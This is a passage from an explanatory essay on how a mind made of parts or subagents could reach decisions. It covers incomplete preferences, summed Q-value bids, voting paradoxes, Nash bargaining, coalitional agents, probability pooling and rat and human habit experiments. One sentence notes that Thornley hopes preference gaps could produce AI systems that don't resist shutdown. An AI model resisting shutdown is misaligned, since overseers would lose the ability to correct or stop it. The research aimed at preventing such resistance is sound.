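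Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain trade as a gamble. If the pepperoni offer follows half the time and John and David would accept it, swapping mushroom for anchovy gives John an average of 2, the same as mushroom, and raises David's from 1 to 2.5, so Caprice requires the swap. If the offer is less likely, John's average falls below 2, and they may keep mushroom.

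One reader argued that keeping mushroom would still be a mistake, because the swap never leaves the pair with a pizza they rank below mushroom and sometimes gets them pepperoni. Thornley rejected this way of judging choices because it can lead to circular preferences.

Philosophers disagree about related cases. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that we must prefer a gamble that gives better overall chances. Opponents hold that we need not prefer it if we are certain that the alternative won't give us an outcome we like less than the gamble's.

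Compared with the vetoes, the randomised pizza contract makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, without changing the chance of anchovy. But on any given evening it only replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and a single agent with these preference gaps considers neither change an improvement. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, the agent must prefer the contract's pattern of trades anyway. It could still adopt that pattern as a plan without forming a preference about anchovy.

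*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalises Thornley's defence. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may choose any plan that is acceptable now and that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The result holds for sequences of choices of any length.

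Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along. For agents that discover options they had never considered, he proves a limit on how far the gaps in their preferences can close. The choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups of options that the agent can't compare with one another. He admits that his argument about agents who know what choices lie ahead is conceptual, and that he did not cover agents who face both chance events and unforeseen choices.

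In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then acts as if its preferences were complete. He has a point about behaviour. When an agent can randomise over plans, any plan that no other plan dominates also maximises some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions. For instance, the randomised pizza contract maximises John's utility plus twice David's, which is 7 for both anchovy and pepperoni and 4 for mushroom.

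Petersen answered that the agent could choose differently if it faced the same options again. If choosing pepperoni over anchovy revealed a preference, we could predict the agent's next choice between them, but it may choose anchovy next time. They agreed that the question was whether the gaps would continue to show in the agent's behaviour, but did not settle it. The answer matters to both because Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

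Petersen and Wentworth also discussed whether incomplete preferences require subagents. Petersen pointed out that his results don't rely on subagents, and that a group whose joint preferences have gaps differs from a single agent whose own preferences have gaps. Wentworth suspected that a single agent would commit itself in advance to whatever its imaginary members would agree on, but said he had never worked through the mathematics. They also counted the members differently. For three options, two of them ranked and the third unranked against both, the theorem Petersen used requires five members and Wentworth needed only two, though neither number is an estimate of how many parts a brain has.

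Among people, the best place to look for lasting gaps would be choices they make regularly. Suppose someone orders either anchovy or pepperoni pizza every Friday. If the person's parts made a contract like John and David's, the choice should settle into a fixed pattern, or at least a small discount should decide it. If the order still varies after years, and a euro off either pizza makes no difference, the gap has lasted. But that would not show whether the cause was committee members defending their toppings or circuits responding to that evening's menu.

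## Bids, votes and bargains: how parts reach one decision

When a change needs every part's consent, a single objection keeps things as they are. But in many decisions, leaving things alone isn't an option. Someone at a desk at six in the evening either keeps working or stops, and one part of them loses either way. Whether the parts are circuits or subagents, the brain needs a way to get a single action from them. It could add up their bids, count their votes or look for a compromise, and the method can change what the person does.

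### Adding up bids

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a complex agent built from simpler subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns by reinforcement. For every available action, it sends a central arbitrator a Q-value, its estimate of the total reward it will get from then on if the agent takes that action. The arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

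An arbitrator can do more with scores for every option than with recommendations. Suppose a sweets part values a donut at 10, a yoghurt at 7 and an apple at 0, while a health part values the apple at 10, the yoghurt at 7 and the donut at 0. If each part only recommended its favourite, the arbitrator would have to choose between the donut and the apple. If it adds the scores instead, the yoghurt gets 14 and the other two get 10 each, so it chooses the yoghurt.

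A Q-value depends on what the agent does later, which no single part decides. Suppose an agent has two parts, and staying put is worth 6 to each. Going leads to a fork where one branch is worth 10 to the first part and nothing to the second, and the other branch is the reverse. If each part assumes it will choose the branch, each bids 10 for going. Those bids total 20, against 12 for staying, so the agent goes, but either branch gives it a total of only 10. According to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Russell and Zimdars call this mistake the illusion of control.

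A small difference in the learning rule determines whether the parts make this mistake. In Q-learning, a part updates its estimate for going by assuming the agent will then take the branch with the highest value for that part. In Sarsa, another standard algorithm, it uses the branch the agent actually takes. Suppose both parts start by bidding 10 for going and have accurate values for each branch. After every trip, each moves its bid a tenth of the way towards the value it got. The total falls from 20 towards 10, and after 16 trips it is below 12, so the agent stays put. This doesn't require either part to have a model of the other. Russell and Zimdars report that Sarsa leads to the best policy for the agent as a whole, while Q-learning in the separate parts does not.

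Overconfident bids can also stop an agent from doing anything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can reach either of two goals, each valued by a different part. Reaching one goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Each part bids 1 for heading to its own goal, nothing for the other goal, and 0.9 for waiting, because its bid is calculated as if the agent will head to its goal next. The bids add up to 1.8 for waiting and 1 for each goal, so the agent waits at every step. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. But choosing at random between equally good options would not help this agent, because waiting has the highest total.

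A person would fit this pattern if they had a tax return and a job application due tonight and started neither. Each part would bid almost as much for five more minutes of delay as for starting its own task, because it expects to get its turn afterwards. This explanation is speculative, but it implies that cancelling one task should make the person start the other sooner. It also does not easily explain why some people procrastinate for years, since parts that learned from experience would have lowered their bids for delay.

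Laroche and colleagues tested several kinds of bidder in a game like Pac-Man, in which a character collects fruit in a maze and avoids two ghosts. They assigned one part to each of the 75 places where fruit could appear. When each part assumed it would control all future moves and looked far ahead, the character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When the parts expected future moves to be random, the character kept too far from the ghosts to collect the fruit efficiently. When the parts tried to predict the character's actual next move, given all the bids, it played almost as well as possible.

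Overconfident parts that cared little about the future also played well, until the researchers added noise to the rewards and the parts could no longer detect distant fruit. Parts that learn by predicting the actual next move are guaranteed to reach the best policy only when every part can see the whole situation. Each fruit's part knew only where the character was and whether its own fruit was still there, but the learning still settled in every experiment.

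Adding bids also assumes that a bid of 5 means the same thing whichever part makes it. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, test this assumption with a simulated rabbit on a five-by-five grid. One module learns to find food and another to avoid a wolf. Splitting the problem makes it easier, because a single learner would face 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf, while each module faces 625. But when Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit's performance fell. With a large enough difference in scale, the wolf module controls almost every move and the rabbit hardly looks for food.

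Simpkins and Isbell replaced the sum with an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each situation. It learned to follow the wolf module when the wolf was near and the food module otherwise, and the tenfold change then made no difference. But the arbitrator needs its own reward, so the problem of comparing food with safety has moved there from the modules. Simpkins and Isbell set that reward at 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf.

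Shard theory may more easily explain how the parts' bids become comparable. If one reward system strengthens all of a person's circuits, their bids could develop on roughly the same scale. Parts with separate reward functions would need another way to make their bids comparable. Some concerns might also need strict priority, so that no amount of pleasure could outweigh a serious danger. An ordinary sum doesn't guarantee this. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* solves the problem in software by transforming the subtasks' values before adding them, so that the total preserves their order of priority.

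### Votes that go in circles

A brain that can't compare the strength of its parts' preferences could count parts instead. Suppose someone has a free evening and three parts, which rank the options as follows:

| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Finish the report | Go to bed early | See friends |
| Rest | Go to bed early | See friends | Finish the report |
| Company | See friends | Finish the report | Go to bed early |

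The report beats bed by two votes to one, bed beats friends, and friends beat the report. Each part has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle, like the earlier circle of donut, bun and apple. If the person compares two options and then the winner with the third, the option they consider last always wins. Whatever controls the order in which options come to mind would then decide what the person does that evening.

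According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the mathematician Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that a person prefers whichever of two options is better on more criteria. He used this to explain experiments in which individuals seemed to have circular preferences. Later critics have argued that such experiments provide no clear evidence of circular preferences, partly because people's choices vary from one occasion to the next.

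The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings into one. Applied to a mind, it asks for a rule that meets five conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings the parts might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties.
- If every part prefers one option to another, so does the person.
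- No part's preferences always prevail.
- The person's ranking of two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Simpkins and Isbell cite earlier work that applies this result to the modules of one agent and conclude that ideal arbitration between modules is impossible. They suggest that their own arbitrator avoids this problem if we treat it as a special module that acts as a dictator.

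A mind made of parts can still decide what to do, because it can pick an action without ranking all the others. The person with the free evening would spend it somehow, though they might choose differently if the options came to mind in another order.

Arrow's rules also use no information about how strongly anyone prefers anything. Summed bids meet all five conditions if the rule can use the strength of the bids. The economist Amartya Sen showed that these strengths must also be comparable between parts.

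Even rough grades can be enough to reach a decision. Suppose the work part rates the report excellent, bed good and friends poor. The rest part rates bed excellent, friends acceptable and the report terrible, and the company part rates friends excellent, the report acceptable and bed poor. These grades fit the rankings in the table. If the person takes the middle grade for each option, bed gets "good" and the other two get "acceptable", so they go to bed early. But "good" has to mean much the same thing to every part. If the parts' standards can differ widely, a result close to Arrow's applies.

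The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to a different condition in discussing conflicts between moral values. She argued that a value's ranking of a given set of options can't change, as a voter's can, so a rule for weighing values needn't handle every possible combination of rankings. Her argument may also apply to a circuit that always favours juice over water, but it applies less well to a part that learns, since one bad experience can reverse its ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, related impossibility theorems may sometimes apply even when the rankings are fixed.

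Wentworth's committee has a counterpart in this literature. The philosopher Allan Gibbard kept Arrow's other conditions but allowed ties that don't carry over, so that A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. He showed that there must then be a group whose members can each veto any strict preference, and whose unanimous preferences prevail. A veto produces a tie in Gibbard's version and leaves the pair unranked in Wentworth's.

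### Bargaining from a fallback

Suppose a person's work part and rest part have to agree on how to spend Saturday. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such bargaining problems in 1950. It starts from a fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. For each option that leaves neither side worse off than the fallback, we calculate how much utility each side gains over the fallback, then multiply the two gains. The solution is the option with the largest product.

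| Saturday | Work | Rest | Sum | Product, fallback (0,0) | Product, fallback (4,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work all day | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Work, with a walk at lunch | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Work until noon | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| Take the day off | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Work refuses |

Adding the utilities favours working all day. If disagreement means dithering until bedtime, which is worth nothing to either part, the Nash solution is to work until noon. If the person instead answers emails when they can't decide, which is worth 4 to the work part and nothing to the rest part, the Nash solution is to work with a walk at lunch. Each option is worth the same to each part as before, but the work part gets a better outcome than before because it has less to lose from disagreement.

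Nash's full theory also allows lotteries between options. With the emails as the fallback, the solution is then a 60 per cent chance of working until noon and a 40 per cent chance of working all day. On average, the work part gets 7 and the rest part gets 2.4. This is worse for work and better for rest than the walk at lunch, and it raises the product of their gains from 6 to 7.2. For voting, *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives examples in which majority preferences have no circles until voters can also choose lotteries between the same options. It also discusses maximising the product of the utilities as an alternative way of reaching a group choice.

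Unlike a sum, the Nash product doesn't need the parts' utilities to share a common scale. If we multiply every utility of the rest part by ten, including its fallback, every product grows tenfold and the order stays the same, but the day off would now have the highest sum. Bargaining can therefore avoid the rabbit's problem, but only if each part has a definite fallback.

It is hard to say what that fallback is for parts of a brain. It could be whatever habit takes over when the person can't decide, in which case changing the habit should change the compromise. We could test this by finding someone who usually drifts into emails and disabling their email account on Saturdays. The Nash solution predicts that they will then plan less work for Saturday, even though they never planned to spend it on emails. If the parts add up utilities instead, their choice shouldn't change, because the four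 plans are worth as much as before.

### Bets between parts

Economists think better of a fixed weighted sum than the Saturday example suggests. John Harsanyi proved that if several parties agree on the likely results of each policy, an agent that serves them efficiently maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Efficient here means Pareto-optimal: no other policy would benefit one party without making another worse off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this result does not hold when the parties have different beliefs.

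In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake none of them has seen yet. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

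No fixed weights produce this policy, because once the robot sees the cake, its colour doesn't affect how much either person values eating it. With equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, since half each scores 20 and a whole cake for either person scores 15. If it gives Alice more than two thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

To carry out the bet, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then saw. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1 so that they add up to one. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, against 20 for half each. The arithmetic resembles Bayesian updating, in which a hypothesis gains probability when it predicts well, but these weights determine how much each person's interests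 count. Critch and Russell show that an efficient agent shifts priority in this way throughout a series of decisions.

If a mind worked this way, its parts would gain influence by predicting well. Suppose a frightened part expects a spider to bite in half of all encounters, while the person's other parts put the chance at 1 per cent. If the two sides start with equal weights, five harmless encounters reduce the frightened part's share to about 3 per cent. The person would then act less afraid, even if the frightened part still expected a bite half the time.

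Ordinary learning could produce the same change in behaviour by correcting the prediction itself. A bet between parts could also shift influence over matters unrelated to the bet, just as the colour of the cake was irrelevant to everyone's enjoyment of it. If the parts settled all their disagreements like Alice and Bob, a frightened part that was wrong about the weather would lose influence over how the person responds to spiders. The brain seems more likely to adjust a part's influence only on the matters that part makes predictions about.

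Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If all the parts use the same world model, they have no disagreement to bet on, and Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough.

### Should an agent ever prefer a coin toss?

Expected-utility theory rests partly on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. So nobody should prefer a coin toss between two options to each option on its own.

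A fair compromise can require this. Suppose one part of a person wants to work all Sunday and another wants to rest all Sunday, and half a day is useless to either. A full day is worth 1 to the part that gets it. Giving the day to either part produces a Nash product of 0, but a coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and a product of 0.25. A person who maximises this product prefers the toss to both outcomes, which breaks the axiom.

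Defenders of the axiom can object that the person could keep tossing coins all Sunday morning. If work wins the first toss, the person again has to choose between spending the day on work and tossing a coin, and the same calculation favours another toss. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of agency, still thinks the axiom is unjustified. He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness because of an agreement they made earlier, or even one they would have made. On this view, the person spends the day on work because the first toss was fair.

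This makes the right choice depend on the past, like the preferences with hidden state that Wentworth described. A brain would need to remember the toss and let that memory affect its next choice. A circuit that responded only to predicted outcomes would favor another toss.

### Ngo's coalitional agents

In 2025 Richard Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI, considered fairness in his theory of coalitional agents, which are made of cooperating subagents that keep their own goals. He thinks combining subagents into one utility maximiser is too inflexible. If Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities must either give all the cakes to one of them or not care how it divides them. If it doesn't care, a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one person. A coin toss would be fairer, but the loser would have good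 reason to break the agreement.

Ngo adds that usually the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent may lie. Voting methods have the same problem. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have answered this objection to his method, the Borda count, by saying that he had designed it for honest people. With four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last. Suppose one part ranks the options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. But if the first part falsely ranks B last, B's total drops to 9 and A wins.

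Ngo therefore proposes that subagents agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each does best by following the rules honestly. His main example is the way children share a cake, where one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. Subagents could also take charge of different kinds of decision, pick one subagent at random to decide, or vote between two options. He thinks they would bargain over procedures rather than outcomes because they can't foresee every decision they will face.

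Ngo arrives at a similar picture from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain is a hierarchy that constantly predicts its own inputs, and a goal is a prediction so rigid that the brain acts to make it come true. When subagents make conflicting predictions, the standard theory holds that the brain averages them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Ngo objects that this rewards subagents for distorting their predictions. He proposes that they instead settle beliefs by trading in a prediction market, choose plans by bidding in auctions, and vote on values. He conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often end up with something like this, but he calls the work vague and tentative.

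Chang, Kaushik and colleagues built the auction part of such a system in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their society of simple, self-interested agents buy the right to act from one another in Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose control is worth 6 to one agent and 5 to another. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 5. If the second bids 7 instead, it wins but pays 6 for something worth only 5 to it. Honest bidding is the best policy whatever the others do. Chang and colleagues proved that in their design, each agent's best strategy also produces the best result for the society. They had to include duplicate agents to maintain competition.

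Readers of Ngo's proposal defended the utility maximiser. One argued that if Alice valued every extra cake equally, she would be happy with an agent that didn't care who got the cakes, because it could give them to whoever was easier to supply. Suppose that on half of all days a kitchen can bake 12 cakes for Alice or 8 for Bob, and on the other days it can bake 8 for Alice or 12 for Bob. Splitting the kitchen's time equally gives each of them an average of 5 cakes a day. Always baking for the person who can get 12 gives each of them an average of 6.

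Ngo accepted the point but thought it depended on ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would have reason to mislead each other about costs during the bargaining. If either later learned they would get no more cakes, they would want to leave. Outsiders could also manipulate the arrangement, for instance by selling ingredients cheaply only if Alice got the results. Ngo sees these problems as signs that the theory of utility maximisation leaves out something fundamental, while his critics see them as practical complications.

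Another reader argued that two merging AI systems would want a result with no alternative that is better for both, and that such results come from maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. They would need coin tosses only in special cases. But Critch and Russell showed that when the two systems have different beliefs, the weights must change as evidence arrives. The argument also assumes that each system can find out what the other wants, which Ngo doubts.

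Another objection was that an agent without subagents could still choose to act as a coalition would endorse. Someone who divides their weekend fairly between work and rest may simply value a balanced life. Ngo's theory would then describe a way of making decisions that a unified agent could adopt, and fair behaviour would not show that the agent had parts.

In a brain, reinforcement could strengthen an exaggerated bid without any plan to deceive, if exaggeration tended to lead to reward. But in shard theory only reward strengthens a circuit, so bids that win and then bring less reward than expected should weaken. This works a little like the Vickrey auction, because it penalises a part for taking control when doing so brings little benefit. It is less reliable when the reward comes quickly and the harm comes later, as with drinking.

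### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalise part of this programme in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and, as in active inference, assume that it favours the outcomes it considers likely. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so an outcome with probability 1 has a utility of 0, and less likely outcomes have increasingly negative utilities.

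Lee and colleagues combine agents using weighted logarithmic pooling. They give each agent a weight, and the weights add up to one. For each outcome, they raise each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight and multiply the results. They then rescale the products so that they add up to one across all outcomes. An agent is compositional if its expected utility is at least as high under the pooled distribution as under its own.

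Suppose a person can spend the evening working late, lying on the sofa or going for a walk. The work part gives these outcomes probabilities of 19, 1 and 80 per cent, and the rest part gives them 1, 19 and 80 per cent. With equal weights, the pool gives the walk about 90 per cent and the other outcomes about 5 per cent each. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51. The pool makes an outcome unlikely if either part strongly disfavours it, which leaves more probability for the walk both parts prefer.

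Averaging the probabilities instead would leave the walk at 80 per cent and give the other outcomes 10 per cent each. Each part's expected utility would fall to −0.81, because its least favourite outcome would become ten times as likely. Lee and colleagues prove that a plain or weighted average can never benefit one member without harming another. They compare averaging to choosing one member at random as dictator.

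Logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone when there are only two outcomes. If one part gives working late a probability of 80 per cent and another gives it 60, an equal pool gives it about 71 per cent. The part that started at 60 gains, since it also prefers working late, but the other part loses. With three or more outcomes, every member of some groups can gain, as in the example of the walk. In other groups, no set of positive weights benefits every member. Lee and colleagues also prove that slightly adjusted copies of a single pool can't all benefit from joining it.

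An agent counts as gaining if it does better in the pool than it would by acting at random according to its own probabilities. This is a low standard, because the agent could also beat random choice by always choosing its favourite outcome. If the work part went for a walk every evening, its expected utility would be −0.22, much higher than it gets from joining the rest part. Its gain from the pool comes from becoming more decisive. The mathematics implies that an agent can gain only if the pool is less random than the agent's own distribution.

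The theory also covers only one decision at a time, with a finite list of outcomes that every agent considers possible. An agent's beliefs and preferences come from the same distribution, so a part that expects an accident also counts as favouring one. Lee and colleagues define a more general version with separate preferences, but their results about two and three outcomes rely on the logarithm. A gain for one part also doesn't guarantee a gain for everything inside it. If the part that wants rest contains smaller parts that want sleep and television, the pool may benefit the larger part as a whole while harming one of the smaller ones.

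### Which methods need parts that understand each other

Simple circuits could carry out logarithmic pooling, despite its elaborate definition. Many artificial networks choose an output by adding up scores for each option, then turning the totals into probabilities with an exponential function. Lee and colleagues point out that if several components contribute to the scores, the network is already pooling them logarithmically. Each component can supply its own score without any information about the others. Chan's toy rule for shards uses the same exponential step.

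The same is true of adding up Q-values, counting votes and taking the middle grade. Even the Nash solution can be reached without bargaining. Maximising the product of the parts' gains is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms, so each part could bid the logarithm of its gain over its fallback. If the fallback on Saturday is emails, the work part bids about 1.4 for working with a walk at lunch, and the rest part bids about 0.4. For working until noon, they bid 0 and 1.4. The totals are 1.8 and 1.4, so the person works and takes the walk. Choices that matched the Nash solution would therefore be weak evidence that someone's parts had negotiated.

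Incentive-compatible procedures require even less of the parts. In a Vickrey auction, a part can bid what control is worth to it without guessing what the others will bid. When one part cuts a cake and another chooses first, the cutter could learn to cut evenly simply because it gets the smaller piece whenever it doesn't. Ngo introduced such procedures to protect subagents from one another's strategies, but they would also suit circuits that have no strategies.

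Deliberate manipulation is harder. In the Borda count, lying about B helps the first part only because B and A are so close. A part facing this situation for the first time would need to know how the others vote. With enough repetition, reinforcement could teach it to lie in the same way.

A part can also improve its position by changing the fallback in advance. Suppose that on Friday the person volunteers to answer the weekend's emails, which strengthens the work part's position on Saturday. As with the detour round the sweets aisle, a circuit could bid for volunteering simply because the shared world model predicts that more work will get done, even though this looks like a clever move by the work part against the rest part.

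Agreements that cover unforeseen decisions are the hardest for simple circuits to imitate. If the parts that favour work and rest agree to alternate free weekends, both must recognise whose turn it is when an unexpected invitation arrives, and the part whose turn it isn't must hold back. If a circuit has only learned how to behave on ordinary Saturdays, nothing makes it hold back unless the person remembers the agreement and cares about keeping it.

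## What human and animal experiments show

A circuit that pushes someone towards an action because it once brought reward should keep pushing for a while after the action stops being worthwhile. A part with a goal should change course as soon as it learns that the action no longer serves the goal. Psychologists test for this difference by changing what an outcome is worth. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and the same pellets later make it ill in another cage. If a simple circuit links the sight of the lever to pressing, the illness hasn't changed that link, so the rat should keep pressing. If part of the rat presses to get tasty food, the rat should press less the next time it sees the lever. Such a part might also take steps to protect its goal, which a simple circuit would not do.

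These are predictions of the simplest version of each model. Pope and Turner's juice shard influences a planner, so it can respond to news about juice. Sotala counts habits as subagents. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a review by Redgrave and colleagues on when habits take over from goal-directed control. Long training, predictable surroundings, stress and some patterns of reward favour habits. An experiment that found only habits, or only goal-directed behaviour, would therefore be a problem for both models.

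### Rats and spoiled food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got another kind for free. The foods were sugar and grain pellets, according to *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019). The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for the others it was the free food.

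When the lever came back, pressing it produced nothing, so the rats could not learn anything new from the results. Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill and now disliked a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats must have known which food the lever produced. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session, had the same result. Psychologists still use this method, which they call outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it.

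Earlier attempts to show this in rats had all failed. Perez and Dickinson trace the failures to the reward schedule. On the ratio schedule that Adams and Dickinson used, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so a rat that presses three times as fast gets three times as much. The earlier experiments used interval schedules, on which food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. Once a rat is pressing fairly often, pressing faster gets it almost no extra food. Perez and Dickinson argue that rats learn what a lever does from the correlation between how fast they press and how much food they get. However, rats that learn to press two levers for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even on interval schedules.

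More practice does not always produce a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses if the lever is always available. But when his group rewarded presses only during a 30-second tone, and in only half of the tones, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. When every tone brought food, rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. His explanation does not cover every case, because when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not every signal brought food. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that even after 100 or more training sessions, rats pressed less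 for alcohol when they had just drunk some, although some individuals had become less sensitive over time.

Bouton's results on context fit shard theory well. Moving a rat to a different box weakens its habits, while its goal-directed actions depend less on place. The move, or an unexpected reward, can also make a habitual rat sensitive to devaluation again. Bouton concludes that the habit suppresses the rat's knowledge of what the lever does without erasing it. Two influences therefore act on the rat's lever pressing, and the surroundings help determine which is stronger.

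*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports the result that is hardest to explain if subagents are well informed. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions to get sugar water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats received an injection that caused nausea immediately after a single session with sugar water. The other eight received it six hours after the session, which did not put them off the sugar.

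The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the final action less than the others did, but the opening action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight away, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the opening action but had no further effect on the final one.

If one part of the rat wanted sugar and directed both actions, a bad experience with sugar should have affected both. It looks as if different processes control the two actions, and the one behind the opening action changes only after the rat tastes the sugar again. A defender of subagents could reply that a goal-directed part was acting on an outdated belief, since the rat could not know that sugar would now taste bad until it tried some. This explains the opening action but not why the final action changed at once.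 Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less after a single illness without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats could reach the food without pushing a panel aside, which may have made the lever press their final action.

### Five failures to create habits in people

Rats form habits with enough of the right practice. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in 31 people, who pressed keys for snacks inside a brain scanner. Those who trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those who trained for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce this effect in a total of 304 people. The last two were replications of Tricomi's study.

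| Task | People | What lost its value | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | Shock to one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | Noise in one ear | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Collecting coins | 43 | Two of four coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | M&Ms or Fritos | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
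| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In the shock task, a signal on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and participants could prevent the shock by pressing a pedal. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrode in full view of the participants, who cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 per cent and to the other signal by 2 per cent. Participants with 33 practice trials adjusted about as well as those with two.

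None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. In the noise task, which came closest, people given 48 trials per signal seemed less flexible than those given four, but people given 96 did not, which is hard to explain if habits grow with practice. In the coin and snack tasks, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

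The Amsterdam group also took a speed test, in which they had less than a second to react and were told to work only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. Each person had already pressed keys more than 11,000 times for the two snacks but could still stop working for either one on request, so their behavior was not purely reflexive. Shard theory can accommodate this result if shards influence a planner, because the planner can predict that more popcorn will be unpleasant. The result would count heavily against the theory if shards only repeated tactics that once brought reward.

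The failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants in every experiment made some responses for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack tasks, although longer training did not increase the number. Even three days of training is short compared with the 66 days that new everyday habits took to form, on average, in a diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues. They also suggest that people may form habits in the laboratory but easily override them. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy and perhaps stressful scanner, which may have made their habits harder to override.

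De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that fits this idea. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate. This is what we would expect if the cinema activated the habit, and it looks more like a shard than any other human result in that literature. However, participants reported their own habits, and people who often eat popcorn at the cinema may also differ from others in other ways.

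### Where human habits do appear

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment from the laboratory to people's phones. Participants could open a game at any time and dig for gold, which was worth real money. The game showed a message, on the third day for some participants and the tenth for others, that their warehouse was full and any more gold that day would be worthless. Opening the game still had a small cost.

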